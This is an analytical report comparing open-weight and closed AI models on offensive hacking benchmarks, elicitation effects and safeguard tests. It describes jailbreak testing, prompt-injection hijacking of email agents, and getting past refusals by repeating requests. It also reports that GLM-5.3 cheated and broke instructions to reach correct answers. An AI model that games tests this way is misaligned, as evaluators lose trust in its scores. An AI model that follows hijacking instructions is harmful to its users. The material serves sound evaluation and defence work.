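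The percentage alone doesn't show what Kimi K3 was missing. It achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it on about 20. A score of 32% is compatible with very different abilities. If every flaw offers all 16 flags, there are 656 in total, and two invented models could score as follows:

- Model A captures the five easiest flags on all 41 flaws: 205 of 656, or 31%. It takes over nothing.
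- Model B captures all 16 flags on 13 flaws and none on the rest: 208 of 656, or 32%. It has 13 exploits that give full control.

Kimi K3's results resemble Model A's. A model that reliably crashes the target is of little use to an attacker who needs full control, however many flags the crashes earn. Zero successes in 41 is far below succeeding on half the flaws, though it doesn't prove that the ability is entirely absent, since a model with a true success rate of a few percent could easily fail every time.

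Averages can also hide rare successes. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. But Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, so the other nine must have averaged only about 15. The two most successful closed models finished in six and seven runs out of ten. With only ten runs, Kimi K3's true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. Even so, UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the one success that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone directs it and gives it initial access. A model can evidently do this without being able to take over V8.

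The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 an ExploitBench score of 24%, but CAISI's own report, finished two weeks earlier, gives 21.4%. Neither document explains the difference. The test in CAISI's report allowed 300 messages per task and automatically prompted models to continue, but the joint assessment doesn't say whether it used the same settings. Chance could explain some of the difference. If the ±0.9 points in CAISI's report is a standard error and the second measurement was equally precise, a difference of at least 2.6 points would occur by chance about once in 25 times. A change in the set-up therefore seems somewhat more likely. Kimi K3 scores higher than GLM-5.2 on either figure, but a two-point difference between scores from separate CAISI documents is weak evidence of a difference in ability.

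### Catching up with the jump of April 2026

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in the company's tests, more than twice its predecessor's score, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

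Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own models and found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do this, five months before the report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in warnings about open-weight models, but here it was reporting a rival's strength, and CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Epoch AI then used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases before users had received the fixes. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim.

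GLM-5.3 was less impressive on longer attacks. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 scenarios with several stages, and it completed 3 of them at least once. Counting a single success is generous, since a model that succeeds once in many attempts gets the same credit as one that always succeeds. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model but still behind the leading models. GLM-5.2 had shown the same weakness. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it did better on self-contained technical tasks than on attacks in several stages or open-ended research on real software.

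In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model had caught up on long attacks too. UK AISI built three new simulated networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones. On one of them, every machine ran antivirus software and weaker login methods did not work, according to Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November, performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on all three networks. Neither model completed the hardest network, so one may still be better than the other at attacks harder than those they managed.

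This result partly answers the question UK AISI left open in July. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, an open-weight model matched the April jump within about seven months. UK AISI judges that the gap between open-weight and closed models has broadly held since July, which means that open-weight models have improved at hacking about as fast as the best closed models.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only a small part of the gain.

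### Why one model has several lags

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured hacking ability in hours of human work, using the time-horizon method developed by the evaluator METR. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, plot a model's success rate against that time, and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Ten security professionals helped calibrate the times for a new set of 291 tasks, according to *Import AI 452*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had time horizons of roughly three hours with a budget of two million tokens.

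GLM-5, an earlier model in Z.ai's series, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study. Lyptus also found that the frontier's time horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If Lyptus measured the lag along that trend, GLM-5 was one doubling behind, so it could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. Over the whole period since 2019, Lyptus found a slower doubling time of 9.8 months, and on that trend the same difference in ability would be a lag of 9.8 months.

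The direct comparisons and indices give the following lags for hacking:

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Lyptus time horizon | Frontier trend | 5.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | None; worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI short tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
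| GLM-5.2 | CAISI hacking index | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | UK AISI new networks | Mythos 5 | 4 months at launch, 5 when the weights came out |

Epoch AI's estimate of the lag uses a different end date from UK AISI's. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the Cyber ECI, a version of Epoch's capabilities index restricted to hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The lag of six to seven months runs from those releases to October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old. Counting only to its launch in August, as UK AISI does in its comparisons, gives about four to five months. Epoch's longer figure therefore doesn't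 show that open-weight models had fallen further behind since July.

Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores depend on only a few tests, and individual tests of GLM-5.3 do give conflicting results. Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of reasoning about software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was only about two months older and was stronger than the models GLM-5.3 matched on Epoch's index. Judging by CyberGym alone, the lag would seem to have almost disappeared.

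A few comparisons show no lag. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* found that GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6 on ten simulated break-ins. The testers had discovered the flaws themselves, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank, so the models are less likely to have seen the answers in training than with a public benchmark. But ten break-ins are a small sample, and UK AISI found that the later GLM-5.2 was only about level with Opus 4.6 on seven times as many tasks.

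Averaging these lags would not produce a better estimate, because an attacker needs a model that can do every step they can't do themselves. The relevant lag is therefore the one for the hardest of those steps. The lag on UK AISI's short tasks is more relevant to a criminal who wants help with reverse engineering, and the lag on The Last Ones is more relevant to one who wants a model to take over a company network unaided.

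### Refusals, filters and cheating

Tests usually count a refusal as a failure, and closed models generally have more safeguards, so refusals tend to make open-weight models' lag look shorter. Suppose closed models can solve 40% of a set of tasks in April and 60% in July, and an open-weight model that never refuses solves 40% in September. The true lag is five months. If both closed models refuse a third of the tasks, regardless of difficulty, their scores fall to 27% and 40%. The open-weight model now appears to match the July model, so the lag appears to be two months.

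Long tasks are especially vulnerable to this problem. An ExploitBench attempt can run to 300 messages, and a single block may end it. If a classifier blocked 1% of messages at random, only about 5% of full-length attempts would avoid a block, and the score would mostly reflect the classifier.

CAISI and UK AISI therefore switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for these tests. CAISI left refusal training in place, so the true lag may be a little longer than it measured.

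Refusals affected open-weight models much less. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a short task, mainly in reverse engineering, but UK AISI got past this by repeating the request a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. In the December test, UK AISI ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it through its API. Kimi didn't refuse any requests, so refusals didn't put it at a disadvantage.

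Cheating, unlike refusals, makes scores too high. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 broke instructions and cheated to reach some correct answers in tests by Irregular. These tests were separate from those in which it completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios, so the finding doesn't directly undermine that result. It does mean that evaluators need to read records of how a model reached its answers, especially when a benchmark checks only the final answer. A model that breaks a test's rules may still be a capable hacker, but its score no longer measures the skill the designers meant to test.

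### Biology

Comparable evidence for biology is scarce. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 and American models sensitive biological questions, but it scored only whether they answered and how much relevant detail they gave, without checking accuracy. A model that gave detailed but wrong instructions could score as well as one that gave correct ones. The results therefore describe safeguards but cannot show how far GLM-5.2 trails in dangerous biological knowledge. UK AISI tested only hacking in its July study and warns against applying the findings to other fields.

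SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks, The Next Web reported. This suggests that the lag is similar in both fields, but a single test of one open-weight model is weak evidence for a general estimate.

General science exams are a poor substitute for tests of practical skill. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%, a difference smaller than the margin of error. They were almost 36 points apart on ExploitBench. If models differ as much in practical laboratory work as they do in building exploits, a multiple-choice exam might not show the difference at all.

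Evaluators publish less about biology partly because the tests are harder to run. A computer can confirm within seconds that an exploit works, but someone has to carry out a laboratory procedure to confirm that it works. That takes time, trained staff and suitable facilities, and would be irresponsible for the most dangerous procedures. Evaluators can ask experts to mark written answers instead, but that is slow and the experts may disagree.

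Publishing biology tests is also riskier than publishing hacking tests. ExploitBench can use real flaws openly because V8's developers have already fixed them. Pathogens cannot be patched this way, and a detailed set of questions with correct answers could help someone make one. CAISI keeps its biology questions private, so outsiders cannot check them or repeat the test.

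## Elicitation experiments: how test effort changes a capability score

In the hacking comparisons, evaluators gave models similar tools and budgets and attributed the remaining score differences to the models. Other researchers keep the model the same and change the scaffold, the prompt, the budget or the servers it runs on. Some of these changes shift a score by more than the gap between the best open-weight and closed models, so a measured lag depends partly on how evaluators tested each side.

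### Scaffolds

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models with a deliberately simple scaffold: a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified with this scaffold, and 62.2% with the best public one. High-scoring scaffolds often use more computing power per task or include instructions written for the benchmark, so part of that gain might not carry over to other work.

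The differences between scaffolds on this benchmark have since narrowed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores from several scaffolds, which range from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Less room at the top of the scale doesn't fully explain this, because the odds of success also vary less, by a factor of 1.3 for the Opus models compared with 2.3 for Sonnet. One possible explanation is that better models need less help from a scaffold.

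Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested that idea and got a mixed answer. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five closed models on 53 easier and 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each, in three scaffolds:

- *ReAct*, the standard loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.
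- *Planner-Actor-Rater*, in which the model plays three roles: it divides up the task, carries out the parts and reviews the progress.
- *Planner-then-executor*, in which the model writes a complete plan without any tools, then starts afresh with the plan and the tools.

The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. A software fault crashed some attempts by Anthropic's models, mostly in the two planning scaffolds, so the result depends on how one counts the crashes.

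| Model | Easier questions, crashes excluded | Harder questions, crashes excluded | Harder questions, crashes counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Anthropic's stronger models depended less on the scaffold on the easier questions, but Opus, the strongest of the three, depended on it most on the harder ones. Its accuracy on those was 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. This 28-point difference assumes that the crashed attempts would have succeeded about as often as the others. If all of them would have failed, the difference is 14 points.

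The scaffold may not be the only cause of either figure, because ReAct also had different tools, including a full web browser in place of a search tool, and had no text editor. The two planning scaffolds shared the same tools, and in Starace's statistical analysis they improved Opus's odds over ReAct by similar factors, about 3.3 and 3.6. Most of the effect on Opus therefore appeared in the switch from ReAct to a planning scaffold, which changed the tools as well. Starace also left the models' reasoning modes off, while most current evaluations turn them on.

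A poor scaffold is unlikely to put a strong model behind a very weak one, but it can easily reorder models released a few months apart. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates the average effects of models and scaffolds across many benchmarks. The best and worst models were 45 points apart, and the best and worst scaffolds only 9. But that range includes weak models, and the leaders are much closer together. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, when they all used the same scaffold. Switching between that scaffold and Claude Code, which Anthropic sells, changed Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points.

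### Prompts and token budgets

Prompt wording can also affect scores. For its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without the prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. The prompt contains no mathematics, so it may have helped mainly by getting the model to state its answer in a form the marking software could recognise. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME-2025, just above Opus 4.8 at 97.1%. A 5% drop would have put GLM-5.2 behind Opus 4.8, at about 94%.

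The token budget can have a much larger effect on long tasks. The Decoder reported that Lyptus found GPT-5.3 Codex had a hacking time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. That increase is about 1.76 doublings, or about ten months of progress on Lyptus's recent trend of one doubling every 5.7 months. This is well over GLM-5's lag in the same study.

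Some of that gain probably came from extra attempts. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task, rerunning only its failures with the same budget would raise its success rate to 75%, because it would solve about half of them on the second attempt and its earlier successes would still count. A cleaner experiment would rerun all the tasks.

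UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives further evidence that test budgets affect scores. UK AISI and Irregular gave models up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns per task. In UK AISI's tests, success rates rose by roughly the same number of points each time the budget doubled. Models could solve about 8% of the tasks with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. UK AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That budget increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add a little over 5 points.

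Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did, so a low budget could hide part of a newer model's advantage. If open-weight models use extra tokens about as well as the older closed models they resemble, a low budget would also make their lag look shorter than it is. UK AISI's July comparison is somewhat reassuring because a larger budget didn't change which closed models the open-weight ones matched, but the comparison didn't include the models behind the April jump.

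Evaluators still have a reason to keep token limits low. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defends a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold, while acknowledging that both understate what models can do. Keeping the setup fixed lets evaluators compare models from different years. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that UK AISI cannot calculate their time horizons.

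Budgets from different evaluators can also use different units. An agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the model may receive the same text hundreds of times. CAISI's *weighted tokens* count output in full, each new piece of input at 23%, and all input, including repeats, at 2%. Suppose a run produces 400,000 tokens of output, from 1 million tokens of unique input and 10 million of total input:

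- Output: 400,000 × 1.00 = 400,000
- Unique input: 1,000,000 × 0.23 = 230,000
- Total input: 10,000,000 × 0.02 = 200,000
- Weighted total: 830,000

This run would fit within CAISI's budget of 1 million for hacking puzzles but not its budget of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. A plain count would give 10.4 million tokens, more than four times UK AISI's limit of 2.5 million. CAISI's budget allows this agent to do far more than UK AISI's does, even though the stated number is smaller.

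The weights roughly follow OpenAI's prices, which are much lower for repeated input than for output. The same weighted budget still costs different amounts with different models. *HarnessPro* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million tokens of new input, $0.50 for repeated input and $30 for output, and GLM-5.2 at $1.40, $0.26 and $4.40. If the provider charges the repeated-input price for the 9 million repeated tokens, the same run costs $21.50 with GPT-5.5 and $5.50 with GLM-5.2.

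### Who runs the weights

A closed model's developer controls how it runs. With an open-weight model, evaluators have to run it themselves or choose a hosting company, and different copies may not perform equally well. One common difference is *quantisation*, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory the weights need, but it rounds the numbers and can make the model perform worse.

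CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own customers. To check for faults, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition.

Reproducing the developer's scores is a good way to catch a badly broken setup, but it can miss smaller problems. GLM-5.2's score on GPQA-Diamond has a standard error of two points, so a loss of two or three points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Exams also don't test parts of the system that agents depend on, such as tool calling. If a faulty server garbles 1% of tool calls at random and each garbled call ends the attempt, about 63% of attempts that need 100 calls would fail because of the server. A test of written answers would not reveal the fault.

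How a model is hosted can limit which tests evaluators can run. In July, UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their hacking tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted before its weights were released. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability used only the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, so it has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. Hosting can also change how often a model refuses, which matters more for tests of safeguards.

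### What academic papers leave out

Readers can allow for these effects only if a study describes its setup, and many academic papers don't. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models. Only 18.4% of the papers examined in full gave the date of testing. Among papers on reasoning models, 21.2% specified whether reasoning was on or off.

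The audit also measured how far the models tested in academic papers trailed the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index and was growing by about 4 points a year. That median is larger than the gap between the best open-weight and best closed models, which Epoch put at about 8 points in May 2026.

However, the 10.45 figure depends on estimated dates because most papers didn't give dates. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model listed in Epoch's index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who record their dates may choose their models more carefully, so the smaller figure may not hold for the other papers.

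Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments, so their audit cannot show how the results would change with newer models or better setups. It does give readers a reason to check which closed model a paper used. Researchers sometimes test a cheaper model, such as GPT-4o mini, when a stronger one from the same family is available. An open-weight model that beats the cheaper model hasn't necessarily caught up with the frontier.

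### The same procedure for every model

A fair comparison could mean putting every model through the same procedure, spending equal effort on finding each model's best setup, or testing each model in the setup a likely attacker would use. UK AISI and CAISI mostly take the first approach, although CAISI follows each developer's advice on settings such as the length of reasoning. The first approach is the easiest for others to check and repeat, and it prevents evaluators from working harder on the model they expect to win.

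However, the same test procedure can suit some models better than others. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds ("harnesses") on 274 simulated office and software tasks. The table shows how far OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol led three open-weight models, in points out of 100.

| Scaffold | Lead over Kimi K3 | Lead over GLM-5.3 | Lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro |
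|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Codex | 4.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| OpenCode | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| OpenClaw | 5.8 | 5.7 | 8.8 |
| Hermes | 3.0 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Goose | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Nanobot | 1.3 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Each model's best scaffold | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol led in every scaffold, but its lead varied widely. An evaluator who used Claude Code would find Kimi K3 almost 12 points behind, while one who used OpenCode would find it 1.5 points behind, even though each evaluator tested every model the same way. Yao and colleagues ran each combination once per task, so differences of a point or two could be chance, but a difference of 10 is harder to attribute to chance.

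On 26 tasks that involved images or other non-text material, even the models' ranking changed with the scaffold. With Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.8 and Kimi K3 scored 28.1. With OpenClaw, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.7 and Kimi K3 scored 72.7. These tasks are too few to establish which model is better, but Kimi K3's very low score with Codex looks more like a compatibility problem than a lack of ability.

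*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found a smaller effect on 36 long AI research tasks. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 Code ranked in the same order whether they ran in Claude Code, their own developers' scaffolds or OpenCode. But moving from Claude Code to the developer's own scaffold raised the average score by 0.055 for the Kimi model and by 0.019 for GPT-5.5. Using Claude Code for both therefore made the Kimi model look about 0.036 further behind GPT-5.5.

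Anyone can also train an open-weight model further on the tools, scaffold and type of task they plan to use, which most developers of closed models don't allow. Testing both models with the same procedure, without changing their weights, ignores this advantage. Malicious fine-tuning experiments try to measure it directly.

UK AISI acknowledged that its July setup probably underestimated open-weight models' maximum capability slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. It didn't report measuring the shortfall, so "slightly" is a judgement. If only the open-weight models had room to improve, their true lag was somewhat shorter than the four to seven months UK AISI found. But its work on token budgets suggests that recent closed models had room to improve too, and if they had more than the open-weight models, the true lag was longer.

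### Equal effort to find each model's best setup

Evaluators can avoid a mismatch between model and scaffold by trying several scaffolds and keeping the best one for each model. The last row of the table does this with Yao and colleagues' results, and all three open-weight models are about 3 to 4 points behind. But the best of seven scores also partly reflects luck, because the more setups someone tries, the more likely it is that one does well by chance.

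To avoid this, Yao and colleagues chose scaffolds using one group of tasks and measured the benefit on another. Compared with using a single shared scaffold, choosing one for each model changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points and increased the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.5 percentage points. A shared scaffold can apparently work nearly as well as individual ones, at least for average scores on these tasks, if evaluators choose it with care, since Claude Code, for example, would have been a bad choice for Kimi K3.

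Equal effort is also hard to define. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of engineers' time tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less on the others. Even if an evaluator spent one week on each model, the closed models might still have an advantage, because their developers had already spent months fitting scaffolds and models to each other. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* estimates that developers' private scaffolds give Claude and Gemini models an advantage of 2–4% over the best open-source ones.

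Even a time limit is hard to set fairly. On SWE-Bench Pro, *HarnessPro* allowed GPT-5.5 20 minutes per task at high reasoning effort and GLM-5.2 two hours at maximum effort. A 20-minute limit for both might have cut off GLM-5.2 because it reasons at length or because its servers were slow, but a sceptic could reasonably object to giving it six times as long as GPT-5.5. Evaluators can equalise time, tokens, money or engineers' hours, but equalising one usually leaves the others unequal.

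### The setup a likely attacker would use

Decisions about misuse should depend on how much help an attacker could get from each model, which varies with the attacker's skill, time and money. Measuring this may require testing the models unequally, such as by fine-tuning the open-weight model but leaving the closed model's safeguards on, because an attacker would face those conditions.

On UK AISI's simulated networks, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI noted that this required no particular technical sophistication from the operator. An attacker who cannot build a scaffold can still pay for a longer run, so a test with a low token limit may underestimate what even an unskilled attacker could do.

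Attackers may also have more time than evaluators allow. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites the security firm Mandiant's finding that in 2025 intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a network before being detected. This is only a rough guide to how long attackers would spend with an AI model, since it covers all kinds of intrusion and excludes preparation. But two weeks is long enough for many attempts, so the price of each attempt matters.

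Using the developers' advertised prices, UK AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its actual costs for the open-weight models may have been different because it didn't use the developers' own services to run them. Prices also change quickly. At the prices CAISI listed for V4 Pro in May, 100 million tokens would have cost $1.45 even if they were all repeated input, the cheapest kind.

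A test that gives each model one run doesn't account for this difference. Suppose that Opus gets one run, V4 Pro gets as many runs as the same money will buy, and V4 Pro has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of completing the attack in each run.

- Number of V4 Pro runs: $85 ÷ $1.19 ≈ 71
- Chance that all 71 fail: 0.99^71 ≈ 0.49
- Chance that at least one succeeds: 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, or about 51%

A model that almost always fails in a single run now has about an even chance of succeeding. Irregular's measure, *cost per success*, divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. For V4 Pro, with a 1% success rate, it would be $1.19 ÷ 0.01 = $119. Opus would have to succeed in at least 71% of its runs to match that. A standard test might not detect a 1% success rate, because a model with that rate would fail ten runs out of ten about 90% of the time.

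The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which may be badly wrong. Suppose there are 50 company networks, and V4 Pro has a 50% chance of breaking into one of them and no chance against the other 49. Its average success rate is still 1%, but with 71 runs at a network picked at random, its chance of success would be about 2% instead of 51%, because repetition doesn't help against the other 49. Real attacks are probably somewhere between these cases. Repeated attempts on a real company also give its defenders more chances to notice, a risk that The Last Ones leaves out.

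UK AISI also compared costs on the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On average, these tasks cost $15.17 each with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In the other pair, they cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4 Pro. For work that V4 Pro can do reliably, an attacker would get about 45 times as much done with it as with Opus 4.5 for the same money. These averages leave out tasks that the open-weight model failed or solved only sometimes, where a more expensive model might be worth the price.

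*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested how far extra spending could help a cheap model. On a hard version of Cybench, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% of the challenges with a limit of $0.80 and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1%, at an average cost of $1.16 per solved challenge. The higher limit narrowed the gap, but V4 Flash still wasn't the better buy at either limit for someone who needed the hardest challenges solved.

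The advantage also depends on which closed model an attacker would otherwise use. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar overall capability, on seven benchmarks. V4 Pro was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. An attacker who could get GPT-5.4 mini to comply would therefore save much less by switching to V4 Pro than UK AISI's comparison with Opus suggests.

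## Tests of safeguards as models are shipped

A capable model helps an attacker only if it complies with harmful requests. Evaluators test this by sending models such requests under the conditions an ordinary user would face, then scoring the replies. Open-weight models have done worse than closed ones in most of these tests. However, evaluators usually test closed models with their developers' filters and open-weight models without filters, which explains an unknown part of the difference.

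### How evaluators score the replies

In a *refusal test*, evaluators send a model plainly worded harmful requests and count how many it answers. CAISI's cyber version, which it used on GLM-5.2, has 30 requests on subjects such as sabotage, writing exploits and evading security software. Each request states a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because defenders do much of the same work for good reasons. An AI grader judges whether each reply fully complies. CAISI also counts how many of the keywords expected in a useful answer appear in the reply, to help spot replies that sound cooperative but contain little of use. CySecBench, one of the tests collected in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), addresses the same problem by grading replies on a scale from a flat refusal to a complete answer with working code.

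A *jailbreak test* wraps harmful requests in text meant to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI inserts known jailbreaks into requests in a test adapted from the academic benchmark StrongReject. The result depends on how many jailbreaks the evaluator tries. CAISI tried 30 public ones on each model and reported the most effective, which is realistic because an attacker would also keep whatever worked best. But the best result of 30 is partly luck. If every jailbreak had an independent 10% chance of working on each request, the best one would usually appear to work on six or seven of the 30 requests, or 20% to 23%. CAISI avoided this problem in its hijacking tests by choosing the best attack on one set of scenarios and measuring it on another, but it doesn't describe doing the same for jailbreaks.

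*Agent hijacking* is an attack on the user of an agent. The user asks for a harmless job, such as a summary of the day's email, and one of the emails contains an attacker's instructions. CAISI's private test, HijackEval, hides such instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated workspace and records whether the agent partly or fully completes the attacker's task. A test in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* is easier to fail, because the model fails if its next step obeys the attacker instead of the user.

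In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) check what an agent has changed in its environment, such as whether an unauthorised payment went through. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it, a failure that a search for refusals would miss.

A model's resistance to hijacking is weak evidence that it resists misuse. It could ignore every instruction hidden in an email and still do whatever its own user asks, including writing malware.

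### Requests with and without a stated purpose

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious requests, even with the most effective jailbreak, which tended to make its replies less detailed. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks. CAISI scored these tasks by counting how many messages, up to 300, a model completed before the model or its filters stopped the work.

The two results are compatible if GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to stated intent. A request for code to sabotage a former employer makes criminal intent explicit, whereas an ExploitBench task supplies a flaw and asks for an exploit, as a security researcher might. CAISI similarly concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when nothing in the request is overtly malicious.

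GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

SaferAI's study found less resistance. According to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (work with both harmless and harmful applications). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. The hacking findings agree with CAISI's ExploitBench result. On biology, CAISI's findings imply that GLM-5.2 held back on at least some questions, so SaferAI's tasks probably sounded less alarming than CAISI's.

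The unfinished benchmark also weakens SaferAI's estimate that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 at hacking. If Opus refused much of the test, SaferAI had at best a partial score to compare with GLM-5.2's.

### Jailbreaks of open-weight and closed models

CAISI's first large comparison of this kind, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (September 2025), found a much larger difference than the GLM-5.2 tests did. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American reference models answered 8%. Agents running on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker's instructions as agents running on American frontier models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, so the results apply to the weights and not to DeepSeek's app.

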